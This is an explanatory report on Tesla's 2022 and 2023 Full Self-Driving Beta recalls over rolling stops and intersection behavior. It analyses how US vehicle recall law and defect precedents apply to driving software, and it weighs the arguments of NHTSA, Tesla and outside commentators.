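# The Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta recalls of 2022 and 2023: rolling stops and behavior at intersections

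## How US recall law applies to driving software

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles in the United States to remove a feature that let its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, roll slowly through intersections where every approach has a stop sign. In February 2023, it recalled 362,758 vehicles because the same software could break traffic rules at intersections and respond wrongly to speed limits. Tesla carried out both recalls with over-the-air updates, which deliver new software wirelessly, without a visit to a workshop.

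Both recalls took place under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), which requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety-related defects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces it. In the 1970s, courts worked out much of what "defect" means in disputes over truck wheels and carburetors. Tesla agreed to both recalls, so no judge had to decide how those precedents apply to software that controls when a car stops and turns.

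### FSD Beta and Level 2

FSD Beta, which Tesla later sold as FSD (Supervised), steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets under a driver's supervision. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which described the second defect and its remedy to NHTSA, classed the software as Level 2 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the vehicle. Tesla added that drivers must intervene whenever safety requires it, and that customers accept this duty before they first use the feature.

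Tesla opened the software to a small group of chosen testers in October 2020. A year later it began admitting owners based on their Safety Score, its rating of how carefully they drove, according to the enthusiast site Not Tesla App's *How Tesla's FSD Beta Has Expanded Over Time*. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2021 Update*, given to investors in January 2022, reported growth from "a couple of thousand" cars in the third quarter of 2021 to nearly 60,000. Canadian owners got access in March 2022. By January 2023 nearly every customer in the United States and Canada who had paid for the package had the software, approximately 400,000 people according to Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2022 Update*. The great majority were in the United States. *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech* (Hetzner, 2023) put the number of Canadian cars with the problem behind the February 2023 recall at 20,667.

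This growth matters for the law because a software release is the same in every car that runs it, whereas a badly made wheel may turn up in only some trucks. Tesla estimated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), and again in 2023, that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. A maneuver that rarely goes wrong will still do so far more often across 400,000 cars than across 2,000.

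### State traffic law and federal vehicle law

States write the rules of the road, and police enforce them against drivers. When the first recall became public, the reporter Tom Krisher noted that police in most states ticket drivers for rolling through stop signs, and a spokesman for the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices, knew of no state that allowed it.

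NHTSA regulates vehicles and their equipment and does not write traffic tickets. Its concern is whether a vehicle puts people at unreasonable risk. A car that breaks a state traffic law therefore does not automatically have a defect under the Safety Act. The violation is better understood as evidence of how the vehicle performs. NHTSA used violations that way in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter telling Tesla that it was investigating reports of FSD maneuvers that might be traffic violations. The agency wanted to assess how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

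Federal oversight also comes late, because manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA writes these standards, which set minimum performance for parts such as brakes, tires and air bags. The agency restated this arrangement in September 2026, when it opened an investigation into Tesla's certification of the Cybercab. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), and Tesla had already put it into commercial service in Austin, Texas.

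As with the rest of the car, no federal official has to approve driving software before Tesla releases a new version. Wheels24 (2016) likewise reported of Autopilot, Tesla's earlier and simpler system, that regulators step in only once problems appear on the road. The recall is therefore NHTSA's main tool against software already in use. The agency can seek one for a safety-related defect even where no federal standard covers the technology. Tesla cited no standard in either of its recall reports, so both recalls depend entirely on the meaning of "defect".

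### The test for a safety-related defect

In a September 2016 enforcement bulletin, NHTSA explained how it applies the Safety Act to automated technology. A recall requires a defect in a vehicle or its equipment that poses an unreasonable risk to safety (NHTSA 2016).

NHTSA counts software as equipment. The Act defines equipment to include any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured, along with anything sold to replace or improve one. NHTSA reads this to cover programs, code and data, including updates that arrive after the sale. When some commenters on the draft bulletin questioned whether software belonged in the definition, the agency replied that its authority over equipment in all forms was unequivocal. The inclusion of later updates is important for Tesla, whose new cars received the relevant releases after production; the company told NHTSA in both recall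 reports that it had not installed them during production.

The statutory definition of a defect is nearly circular, since a defect includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". The definition does not mention design, but NHTSA holds that a defect can lie in the design, and cites a federal appeals decision that lawyers call "Wheels". That decision supports NHTSA's view somewhat indirectly, because the dispute was about wheels that broke. But the court quoted a 1974 congressional report that listed design alongside performance and construction, and the Act's definition of motor vehicle safety also refers to risks that arise from design.

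*United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975), known as "Wheels", is still the main authority on defects generally. General Motors had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of three-piece wheel that could fail suddenly, and the government produced sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause. General Motors wanted to count only failures in trucks loaded within its specifications. Judge Leventhal, writing for the court, rejected both positions. He held that a vehicle or part has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes any abuse by owners that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Failures from age and wear do not count. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that gross, unforeseeable abuse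 caused the failures.

Counting failures is a suitable test for a defect when nobody knows why a part breaks. NHTSA considers the count unnecessary when engineers know the cause of a hazard, and it wrote that software with such a hazard is defective even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. This reasoning would fit the 2022 recall well, because Tesla had programmed the behavior and could list the exact conditions that triggered it. It fits the 2023 recall less well, because Tesla reported no cause in its filing.

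The case law behind this part of the bulletin is also fairly thin. The "Wheels" court allowed the government to prove a defect from failures without showing a cause, and NHTSA infers that a known cause must also be enough without failures. The agency's other authority is a 1977 decision known as "Carburetors", but General Motors had conceded the defect in that case and the record contained at least 665 engine fires. Neither court had to decide whether NHTSA's inference is correct. The inference does fit the purpose of the Act. Judges in both cases treated the law as preventive, and it would be odd to wait for crashes once engineers can explain why they will happen.

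The "Carburetors" case gives much firmer support on unreasonable risk. A plug in the carburetors of some 1965 and 1966 General Motors cars could come loose and spill gasoline onto the engine. The company argued that most of the fires had already happened, and its expert predicted between less than one and three further injuries. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Wright (1977) accepted those figures for the sake of argument and still required the company to warn owners. He wrote that the purpose of the Act was to prevent serious injuries "before they occur".

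NHTSA concludes from this that risk depends on future harm. In general, more than a negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths must be likely. If the hazard is severe enough, a very small expected number is sufficient, even if nobody has been harmed yet. In each case, the agency considers the system involved, the likelihood, frequency and severity of the hazard, and whatever engineers know about its cause.

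A manufacturer could point out that Wright tied the ruling to a carburetor that was "admittedly defective and clearly dangerous", and that Leventhal had insisted on a commonsense balance between safety and cost, which doesn't require anyone to build vehicles that never fail. It is debatable how close a slow roll through an apparently empty intersection comes to the danger of an engine fire.

Foreseeable misuse matters especially for Level 2 systems, which depend on a person paying attention. In "Wheels", General Motors' lawyer had admitted that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", and the court saw no reason to protect only careful owners. NHTSA applies the same reasoning to drivers who stop watching the road. In its bulletin, the agency gives the example of a semi-autonomous system that lets the driver give up control but does not adequately allow for a distracted driver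 who must suddenly take it back. NHTSA considers that such a system may pose an unreasonable risk, so a manufacturer cannot rely solely on an instruction to stay alert.

A company's statements to its customers probably affect how much misuse it should expect. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla to "revisit its communications" because the company's public messages suggested that its cars could drive themselves, while its manuals required supervision (Krisher, 2024, *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*).

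The bulletin is guidance. NHTSA stated in it that the document lacks the force of law and that the agency may revise it without notice. If a manufacturer refused a recall, a court would hear the evidence afresh, with the burden of proof on the government, and would apply the statute and the precedents. The court would probably accept the passages that restate "Wheels" and "Carburetors", but it would be less likely to accept the claim that software can be defective without a single recorded failure.

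### How a recall starts

Most recalls begin with a decision by the manufacturer. Under *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a section of the U.S. Code, a company that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it relates to safety must notify the government, owners and dealers. The company thus has some freedom in judging whether a safety defect exists. In an October 2021 letter reported by Teslarati, NHTSA reminded Tesla that the company has five days to notify the agency. Letters to owners must follow within 60 days of that notice, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*.

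NHTSA can also order a recall, but that takes much longer. Its booklet for vehicle owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, describes how the agency's investigators screen complaints, open an investigation and collect data from the manufacturer. If they conclude that a safety defect exists, a panel of experts from across the agency reviews their case. If the panel agrees, the investigators send the manufacturer a letter requesting a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the statute allows the government to make an initial decision, which it must publish. The government must then let the manufacturer and anyone else with an interest argue against that decision before it can make a final one and order a recall. The manufacturer can then challenge the order in federal court.

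Both sides have good reasons to stop well before this point. The wheel investigation began after a complaint in September 1968, and in 1975 the appeals court overturned the government's early victory because the cause of the failures was still in dispute. Manufacturers also risk large fines. In "Carburetors", the trial court fined General Motors $400,000, then the maximum, for defying the order, although the appeals court told the trial court to reconsider the amount.

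This is why nearly all recalls are called "voluntary". Many are, since NHTSA says manufacturers make most recall decisions before the agency gets involved. But companies also use the word for recalls that follow a good deal of prompting from regulators without a formal order. Tesla described its 2022 decision as voluntary after two meetings with NHTSA. It used the same word in 2023, when the agency had explicitly asked it to file a recall notice. Fortune (2023) reported that regulators had "pressured" the company.

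Tesla stated on record in 2023 that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis, but the letter it prepared for owners, *Important Safety Recall*, said the company had decided that a safety-related defect existed. Tesla had little choice of wording because, as Leventhal noted in "Wheels", NHTSA regulations adopted in 1973 require recall letters to acknowledge a safety defect and forbid any suggestion that the problem is not one.

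## The 2022 recall: can a deliberate design choice be a defect?

The truck wheels and carburetors in the leading defect cases failed in ways General Motors had not wanted. The feature behind recall 22V-037 worked as Tesla had designed it. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, Tesla explained that the "rolling stop" function let a car pass through an all-way stop at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph without first halting, provided that:

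1. the driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop;
3. the car was traveling below 5.6 mph;
4. the software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
5. the software detected no relevant pedestrians or bicyclists there;
6. the car had sufficient visibility on its approach;
7. every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

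If any condition was not met, the car would come to a complete stop. Most of these conditions depended on the software interpreting the scene correctly. Stumpf (2022) pointed out in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* that the car had to recognize the all-way stop and the speed limits as well as the traffic. Tesla listed no condition about schools, playgrounds or slippery roads.

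Tesla met NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the function and its operating limits. It decided on January 20 to issue a recall and filed its report a week later. At that point it knew of no warranty claims, field reports, crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the feature. The remedy was to disable the function in a software release due in early February and in every later release. Teslarati reported that the release notes for FSD Beta 10.10 included the change.

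Tesla and NHTSA described the origin of the recall a little differently. Tesla told customers in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that it had "proactively issued" the recall. NHTSA said, in a statement that appears in TechYes' *Tesla rolling stop disable recall nhtsa update*, that the recall followed discussions "about our concerns".

### When the cars began to roll

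Some accounts of the recall merge two software releases that came a year apart. According to the recall report, Tesla introduced the rolling-stop function on October 20, 2020, in the release for its first small group of testers. Tesla added the driving profiles in October 2021, letting the driver choose "Chill", "Average" or "Assertive". Stumpf noted that both "Average" and "Assertive" came with a warning that the car "may perform rolling stops".

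Stumpf nevertheless dated the function itself to October 2021, citing the recall report. Krisher's report for the Associated Press and one in Insurance Journal gave the date as "Oct. 20" with no year, which readers in February 2022 would naturally take to mean 2021. The testers' experience supports the earlier date. In *Tesla forces us to ask if cars should drive like humans*, Ingram and Kolodny report that a YouTuber who reviews Tesla software told them his car had made rolling stops for over a year before Tesla disabled them. They also mention a driver's video of a rolling stop from September 2021, a month before the profiles existed.

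The earlier date makes the safety record look weaker, because only a couple of thousand cars had the software for most of the fifteen months without a known crash. It also makes it unclear whether the first testers consented to rolling stops. Tesla's first condition was that the driver had enabled the function in the profile settings, but the function was about a year older than the profiles. Tesla did not explain what the first testers had to switch on. They may have had some other setting, or their cars may have rolled through stop signs by default.

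According to Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws*, the feature drew little attention until The Verge published an article about the "Assertive" profile on January 9, 2022. Tesla first met with NHTSA the next day. Insurance Journal reported that attention on social media had prompted the agency's questions. Shortly before the recall, Streetsblog wrote that "assertive mode" was unlikely to lead to one soon.

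### NHTSA's argument

When the recall became public, NHTSA said that the Safety Act prohibits the sale of vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". Because Tesla had agreed to the recall, the agency never had to argue the point at length. Its statement and the recall documents imply an argument with four premises:

1. The software drives the car into an all-way-stop intersection without stopping.
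2. This raises the risk of a collision.
3. The added risk is unreasonable.
4. It makes no difference that Tesla intended the behavior.

Nobody disputes that the cars rolled through stop signs. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. The recall report gives a maximum of 5.6 mph, which is compatible with Musk's account only if 2 mph was a typical speed. NHTSA had to consider what the software allowed.

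Musk denied that there was any safety issue, but Tesla's own filing conceded that entering such an intersection without a complete stop "may increase the risk of collision". NHTSA used similar language in *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), its letter acknowledging the recall. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA estimated how large the increase was. The concession is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Tesla had already decided to file and manufacturers are asked to describe a safety risk on the recall form.

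### What human drivers do at stop signs

Most drivers do not stop completely at a stop sign when they see no other traffic. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a review on the Arizona cycling law site AZ Bike Law, collects counts from several decades. In 1968 Johannes Feest found that about 15 percent of drivers stopped fully when there was no cross traffic, while 58 percent rolled through at 2 to 10 mph and 22 percent at 10 to 20 mph. In a 1997 count in Gwinnett County, Georgia, only 7.4 percent stopped completely. That count is closer to the Tesla case because it covered all-way stops. Other counts in the review range from 1 percent, at four residential junctions where the signs were mainly meant to slow traffic, to about 24 percent.

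J. M. Mounce's 1981 study of 2,830 observations at 66 intersections found that stop-sign violations became less common as traffic on the main road increased, and were more common where drivers had a clear view. Tesla's conditions followed much the same pattern, since the car was supposed to roll through only at low speed, with good visibility and nobody nearby. If the software could reliably tell when those conditions held, it drove through stop signs more carefully than many people do.

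Imitating human drivers may even have a safety benefit. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* found that many drivers in Los Angeles made "California rolls", a common name for rolling stops. It suggested that such data could help automated cars drive more like people and so avoid rear-end collisions. Tesla gave neither this reason nor any other in its recall report.

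Many crashes happen at stop signs, but it is hard to tell from the statistics how many involve slow rolls. According to *Analysis of motor-vehicle crashes at stop signs in four U.S. cities* (Retting, Weinstein and Solomon, 2004), police report nearly 700,000 crashes a year at stop signs nationally, about a third of them with injuries. Stop-sign violations accounted for about 70 percent of the crashes in the four cities, but a driver can also violate a stop sign by stopping and then pulling out in front of someone. A 2000 study of rural two-way stops, quoted by AZ Bike Law, attributed most crashes to drivers who entered the main road without enough time to get clear, probably because they had missed or misjudged the oncoming traffic, rather than to disregard for the sign.

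None of this work compares the crash rate of a slow roll through an apparently empty all-way stop with that of a full stop at the same place, which is the comparison needed to support NHTSA's second premise. The premise is plausible, and Tesla conceded it, but there is little public evidence for it.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022), a post on his site 4brad, and in replies to readers beneath it, that rolling through a deserted intersection is safe. He wrote that many countries with better safety records than the United States rarely use stop signs and rely instead on yield signs and roundabouts, where drivers go through without stopping if the way is clear.

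This is a good argument for replacing some American stop signs, but a less convincing defense of software that rolls through existing ones. Pedestrians know that cars may keep moving through a roundabout, but they have reason to expect every car to halt at an all-way stop. Philip Koopman, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that towns often install four-way stops to protect children where there is no crossing guard. Tesla's limit of 30 mph on all approaching roads would have concentrated the rolling stops on quiet streets like these.

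### Stopping distance and detection

Templeton also argued that a rolling stop is not going to make a car hit somebody, because the car can stop in 1.1 feet (0.34 m) at the speed in question. That distance assumes braking at about 0.95 g, close to the limit for ordinary tires on dry pavement, and no delay before the brakes act.

The table below uses a gentler deceleration of 0.7 g. Its figures are illustrative calculations and do not come from Tesla or NHTSA. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so at 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) it is 2.5² / (2 × 6.9), or about 0.45 m. If the software misses the hazard and the driver has to step in, the car keeps its initial speed while the driver reacts, which is assumed to take 1.5 seconds.

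| Speed | Software detects the hazard and brakes at once | Driver reacts for 1.5 seconds, then brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 mph (Tesla's ceiling) | 0.45 m | 4.2 m |
| 2 mph (Musk's figure) | 0.06 m | 1.4 m |

A pedestrian the software has detected is therefore fairly safe at either speed, at least on a dry road. On ice, with braking of perhaps 0.1 g, a car at 5.6 mph would slide about 3.2 m even with instant detection. If the software misses the pedestrian, the driver has to stop the car, and 4.2 m is enough to carry it across a typical crosswalk. The low speed limits the harm if the car hits someone, but stopping in time depends mostly on who notices the hazard and when.

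Koopman objected to the feature because Tesla's machine-learning system could easily misidentify objects. He asked what would happen if it classified a child crossing the street as not "relevant". The car would then not brake, even if its cameras had captured the child clearly. He also told Streetsblog that a car cannot detect every vulnerable road user, such as someone who steps out from behind a bush, and that Tesla already knew its beta software had defects.

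*Tesla Rolling Stops* (2022), a list of ten objections, went further, stating that cars running the software regularly tried to hit things they had already detected and displayed on the screen. If so, the software could not be trusted to judge when an intersection was clear. The list appears to be Koopman's work, since a commenter on Templeton's site quoted part of it under his name.

Templeton accepted that a car could hit somebody if its perception failed completely and the driver was not paying attention. But he added that this was true everywhere the software drove, and that the software did "vastly more dangerous things" than rolling stops. He has a point, because a full stop does not fix bad perception. A car that has not detected a child will stop at the line and may then drive toward the child.

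*Tesla Rolling Stops* argued that even someone who approves of rolling stops should want the car to stop fully, because the person supervising it needs time to check the intersection before it moves off. A car at 5.6 mph covers the last five meters before the line in two seconds, and in that time the driver has to work out whether it will stop at all. The recall makes most sense as a way to give the driver a better chance to catch a mistake, since the remedy Tesla described did not improve how the software recognized people or vehicles.

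### Was the risk unreasonable?

The third premise depends partly on how many collisions to expect. If 60,000 cars, roughly the number with the software in January 2022, each rolled through two stop signs a day, they would make about 44 million rolling stops a year. If one in a million caused a collision that a full stop would have prevented, there would be about 44 such collisions a year. If the rate were one in a billion, the expected number would be close to zero. Nobody outside Tesla had the data to tell which rate was more accurate, and Tesla may not have known either.

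In "Wheels", the court called for a commonsense balance between safety and cost, and here the balance favors NHTSA even if the risk was low. A rolling stop saves a few seconds per intersection, and removing the feature required only a software update that Tesla could send without charge. Because the remedy was so cheap, the agency did not need to prove a great danger to have a reasonable case.

Rolling stops also have a smaller benefit than some other ways an automated car might break the law. *Tesla Rolling Stops* contrasted the feature with crossing a centerline to get around a disabled vehicle, where the car would otherwise be stuck. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told Ingram and Kolodny that it programmed its cars to break traffic laws only when those laws conflicted, as when a car crosses a double yellow line to give a cyclist more room. Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, said that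 its cars followed all traffic laws. Tesla's feature made the trip slightly quicker and perhaps more natural for the passengers, but the car could have completed the trip without it.

### Intent and responsibility

NHTSA's fourth premise is probably correct, although the rolling stop was not a defect in the everyday sense, which usually means a departure from what the maker intended. If intent were a defense under the Safety Act, a manufacturer could avoid a recall for any hazard by writing it into the specifications. The premise also fits the agency's long-held view that a defect can lie in a vehicle's design.

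Still, intent does not show that a design is unsafe. Manufacturers deliberately build cars that can exceed every speed limit in the country, and Streetsblog noted that none has faced prosecution for it. Templeton made a similar comparison, writing that NHTSA has never objected to a cruise control that a driver can set to 100 mph, and that if the driver does not brake, "every other car made will just drive through the stop sign". Tesla's system did brake for the driver, and NHTSA objected because it did not bring the car to a full stop.

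The comparison overlooks the driver's reliance on the software. In an ordinary car, drivers know that the car won't stop at a stop sign unless they brake. A driver using FSD Beta leaves the braking to the software and watches to see whether the car stops. If it rolls through, the software has controlled that maneuver, although the driver remains legally responsible and could be ticketed.

*Tesla Rolling Stops* made this its main ethical objection. A driver who sets cruise control above the speed limit chooses to do so on a particular road and can see the conditions, whereas Tesla's setting authorized violations at every qualifying intersection until someone changed it. The list proposed an alternative in which the car would slow for the sign and the driver would tap the accelerator to continue without a full stop. The paper did not endorse driving this way, but the alternative shows that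 Tesla could have offered the convenience while leaving the decision to the driver each time.

Templeton replied that testers had agreed to use software they knew could do thousands of illegal and dangerous things, and that the rolling stop was simply the only deliberate one. Yet he accepted that many users had not known their cars could roll. The label in the profile menu was little help because it gave no speed or conditions. Some Tesla fans quoted by Streetsblog thought it probably referred to places such as driveways and parking lots rather than stop signs. It is difficult to treat the setting as informed consent if enthusiasts who followed every release could misread the label, and pedestrians had not agreed to anything.

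Templeton's criticism is stronger on NHTSA's authority. He called the recall a new power for the agency. He argued that its role was to decide whether a car was safe to sell, and that it had never treated how a car obeys traffic law as part of that role. He said it was unsettled whether the agency had this authority.

NHTSA had asserted its power over software in 2016, and Tesla had recalled nearly 12,000 cars in late 2021 because a software error could trigger the emergency brakes. The closest precedent for action against a feature that worked as planned came in December 2021, only weeks before the rolling-stop recall. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation, into Tesla's decision to let people play video games on the center screen while the car was moving, and Tesla agreed to stop allowing it. The rolling-stop recall applied similar reasoning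 to a deliberate choice about how the car drove. Tesla did not contest the recall, so no court has ruled on whether NHTSA was right.

The recall also shows that deliberate behaviors are the easiest for the agency to act on. The rolling stop had a written list of conditions and could be switched off, so NHTSA did not have to establish a cause or wait for an engineering solution. If Templeton was correct that the software did far more dangerous things by accident, the agency had begun with one of the lesser hazards.

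### The senators' letter

On February 8, 2022, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey wrote to Musk that Tesla's design choices "seemingly encourage unsafe driving habits" (U.S. Senate, 2022). They called the recall a step forward that should never have been necessary. They asked six questions, including who had approved rolling stops, what alternatives Tesla had considered, and whether any other feature broke traffic laws or let drivers direct the car to break them.

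According to Insurance Journal (2022), Tesla's public policy director, Rohan Patel, wrote in a March 4 reply that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving helped customers drive more safely than the average American driver, but that both "require the constant monitoring and attention of the driver". The rolling stop is hard to reconcile with that requirement because it gave an attentive driver less time to intervene.

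In a May 2023 letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Blumenthal, Markey and five colleagues complained that Tesla had failed to answer the question about traffic laws. By then Tesla had issued the February 2023 recall, which again covered rolling through stop signs, among other behaviors.

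## The 2023 recall: can breaking traffic rules be a defect when a driver supervises?

On January 25, 2023, about a year after the rolling-stop recall, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about FSD Beta in four kinds of road situation and asked the company to file a recall notice. They met "numerous times" over the following days, according to Tesla's recall report, to discuss the concerns and Tesla's proposed software changes. On February 7, Tesla decided on a recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla did not explain what it disagreed with. By February 14, it had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. It filed the report for recall 23V-085 the next day.

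NHTSA had found the problems in its own tests (Krisher, 2023, *Regulators force Tesla to recall 363,000 'Full Self-Driving' vehicles*). The tests were part of an engineering analysis, the stage after a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA had opened the analysis in June 2022 because cars using Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. The agency told the car site autoevolution that FSD Beta posed an unreasonable risk "based on insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws" (*What Is Behind the Massive Tesla FSD Recall*).

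### Four behaviors in two wordings

The table compares the wording of Tesla's recall report with that of *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023), NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall.

| Behavior | NHTSA | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow lights | Entering "during a steady yellow traffic signal without due caution" | "traveling or turning through certain intersections during a stale yellow traffic light" |
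| Stop signs | Entering "without coming to a complete stop" | "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain intersections |
| Speed limits | Responding "insufficiently to changes in posted speed limits", or not allowing adequately for a driver's choice to exceed them | "adjusting vehicle speed while traveling through certain variable speed zones" |
| Turn-only lanes | "traveling straight through an intersection while in a turn-only lane" | "negotiating a lane change out of certain turn-only lanes to continue traveling straight" |

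A "stale" yellow light has been on for a while and will soon turn red. Most states let drivers enter an intersection on yellow, so NHTSA's complaint was more about caution than legality. Braking hard risks a rear-end collision, while continuing may leave the car in the intersection when cross traffic starts to move. At 40 mph, a car 5 meters long needs about 1.4 seconds to clear an intersection 20 meters across. According to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, the updated software would weigh the braking needed to stop against the time needed to cross and the distance the car would cover before the light turned red.

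The two accounts differ most over stop signs. Tesla's wording implies that the car did stop, but so briefly that people might not notice. If so, it may not have broken the law, since traffic codes generally require a complete stop but set no minimum time. NHTSA wrote that the car might not stop completely, and neither side gave the speeds that would show whether it did. Tesla added that the problem arose particularly when the intersection was clear, which was also when its cars had been programmed to roll through before the 2022 recall. Its remedy changed how the car slowed down, to make the maneuver "feel more perceptible and natural". Tesla did not promise in the release notes that the car would always come to a complete stop.

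The speed problem was that the car could respond too little to changes in the posted limit and could mishandle the offset, the setting drivers use to exceed the limit. Tesla had let drivers set the offset as a fixed number of mph or as a percentage. A fixed offset of 15 mph puts the car 25 percent over the limit in a 60 mph zone but 60 percent over in a 25 mph zone. Tesla removed the fixed option and made the car respond earlier to the signs it detected. It also added a glow on the screen when the set speed was more than 50 percent above the detected limit. Drivers could still set the car to speed, and a setting of 37 mph in a 25 mph zone would not trigger the glow.

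Tesla's update did not rule out going straight from a turn-only lane, but the software would now treat the maneuver as a lane change and use the turn signal. This should help, because a driver waiting in a side street may assume that a car approaching in a turn-only lane is about to turn, and pull out. The maneuver is still illegal where the road markings forbid it, even with a signal.

### From one feature to general driving ability

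In the 2022 recall, Tesla could remove the rolling stop without changing how the car drove elsewhere. The 2023 recall instead concerned how well the software drove. A car needs some way to handle yellow lights, so Tesla had to improve the existing one.

Tesla did not report the cause of the defect. On the recall form, it gave the defective component as all versions of FSD Beta before the one with the remedy, which identifies the software to replace but doesn't explain what was wrong with it. Tesla also described the remedy vaguely, writing that the update "will improve" how the car handled the four situations. It set no target, such as a maximum rate of failed stops, so owners had no standard for judging whether the update had worked.

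NHTSA treated the filing as incomplete. In its letter, it asked for a description of Tesla's program for remedying the defect and told the company to submit an amended report. It did not explain what was missing, so the request may have been a formality.

Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that a software update could fix everything. He told Krisher that Tesla relied only on cameras and artificial intelligence, that cameras "can miss a lot of things", and that Tesla would have fixed the problems long before if it could. His doubt was reasonable because Tesla had reported no cause. His point about cameras fits this recall less well, because several of the faults look more like bad decisions than missed objects. Radar and laser sensors also help a car locate objects, but they don't show whether a light is yellow.

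### The two arguments

Tesla's agreement to the recall again spared NHTSA from arguing its case in full. The agency's letter and public statements suggest this argument:

1. FSD Beta sometimes breaks traffic law or drives unpredictably at intersections and around speed limits.
2. Driving this way makes a collision more likely.
3. The supervising driver will not always correct the car in time.
4. The remaining risk is unreasonable.

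Tesla's side also has to be pieced together, mostly from how it described the defect:

1. The maneuvers occur only in rare circumstances.
2. A Level 2 driver has agreed to watch the road and intervene.
3. A driver who does so can prevent a collision.
4. The remaining risk is therefore small, and it comes from the driver's failure to supervise.

### How rare were the violations?

Krisher and Hetzner both attributed the claim that the behavior was rare to NHTSA, but it comes from Tesla's recall report, and NHTSA did not repeat it in its letter. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA gave a rate per mile or per intersection in these documents. The Autopian's *The Feds Finally Crack Down On Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* says the site had seen "plenty" of such behavior from FSD Beta, and sometimes significantly worse, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

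The 18 warranty claims are poor evidence for either side. The earliest claim is from May 2019, about 17 months before Tesla released FSD Beta to its first testers, so at least that one can hardly concern the software. The latest is from September 2022, and the wide release came after that, in the fourth quarter, according to the Reuters report in Rappler. A driver who brakes when the car fails to stop also has little reason to file a warranty claim.

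Tesla's safety statement was also narrower than in 2022. In the rolling-stop report, Tesla said it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths, but in 2023 it said only that it knew of no injuries or deaths. NHTSA later classified 75 of the crashes it reviewed as FSD Beta crashes, one of them fatal (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). Sixty of these, including the fatal one, came from reports it gathered between August 2022 and August 2023, as the software spread to many more cars. The agency did not sort the crashes by maneuver, so they do not contradict Tesla's statement about the four behaviors.

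### Does supervision answer the complaint?

Tesla's appeal to driver supervision conflicts with the rule on foreseeable misuse, which NHTSA had already applied to the company eight months before the recall. When NHTSA upgraded its Autopilot investigation in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), it wrote that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable.

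NHTSA had good evidence of inattention, although most of it concerned Autopilot. In all eleven crashes at emergency or road maintenance scenes for which it had detailed data, the cars had detected the drivers' hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. In its 2024 analysis, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of them it was five seconds or more. The agency found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for attention.

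NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla had already recalled Autopilot too, conceding in December 2023 that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

These figures come only from crashes, so they do not measure how often drivers caught a mistake in time. People using FSD Beta may also have watched more closely than people using Autopilot, since they had more to correct on city streets. Vice's *US Gov Says Tesla Self-Driving May Cause Crashes, Issues Recall* described videos, going back to early 2021, in which drivers stepped in to prevent collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and pillars.

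The harder problem for Tesla is that even attentive drivers may not react in time. In its description of the defect, Tesla conceded that a violation could happen "before some drivers may intervene". Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon professor who had criticized the rolling stops, also warned on LinkedIn that drivers might not have enough time to react in any of the four situations, according to autoevolution.

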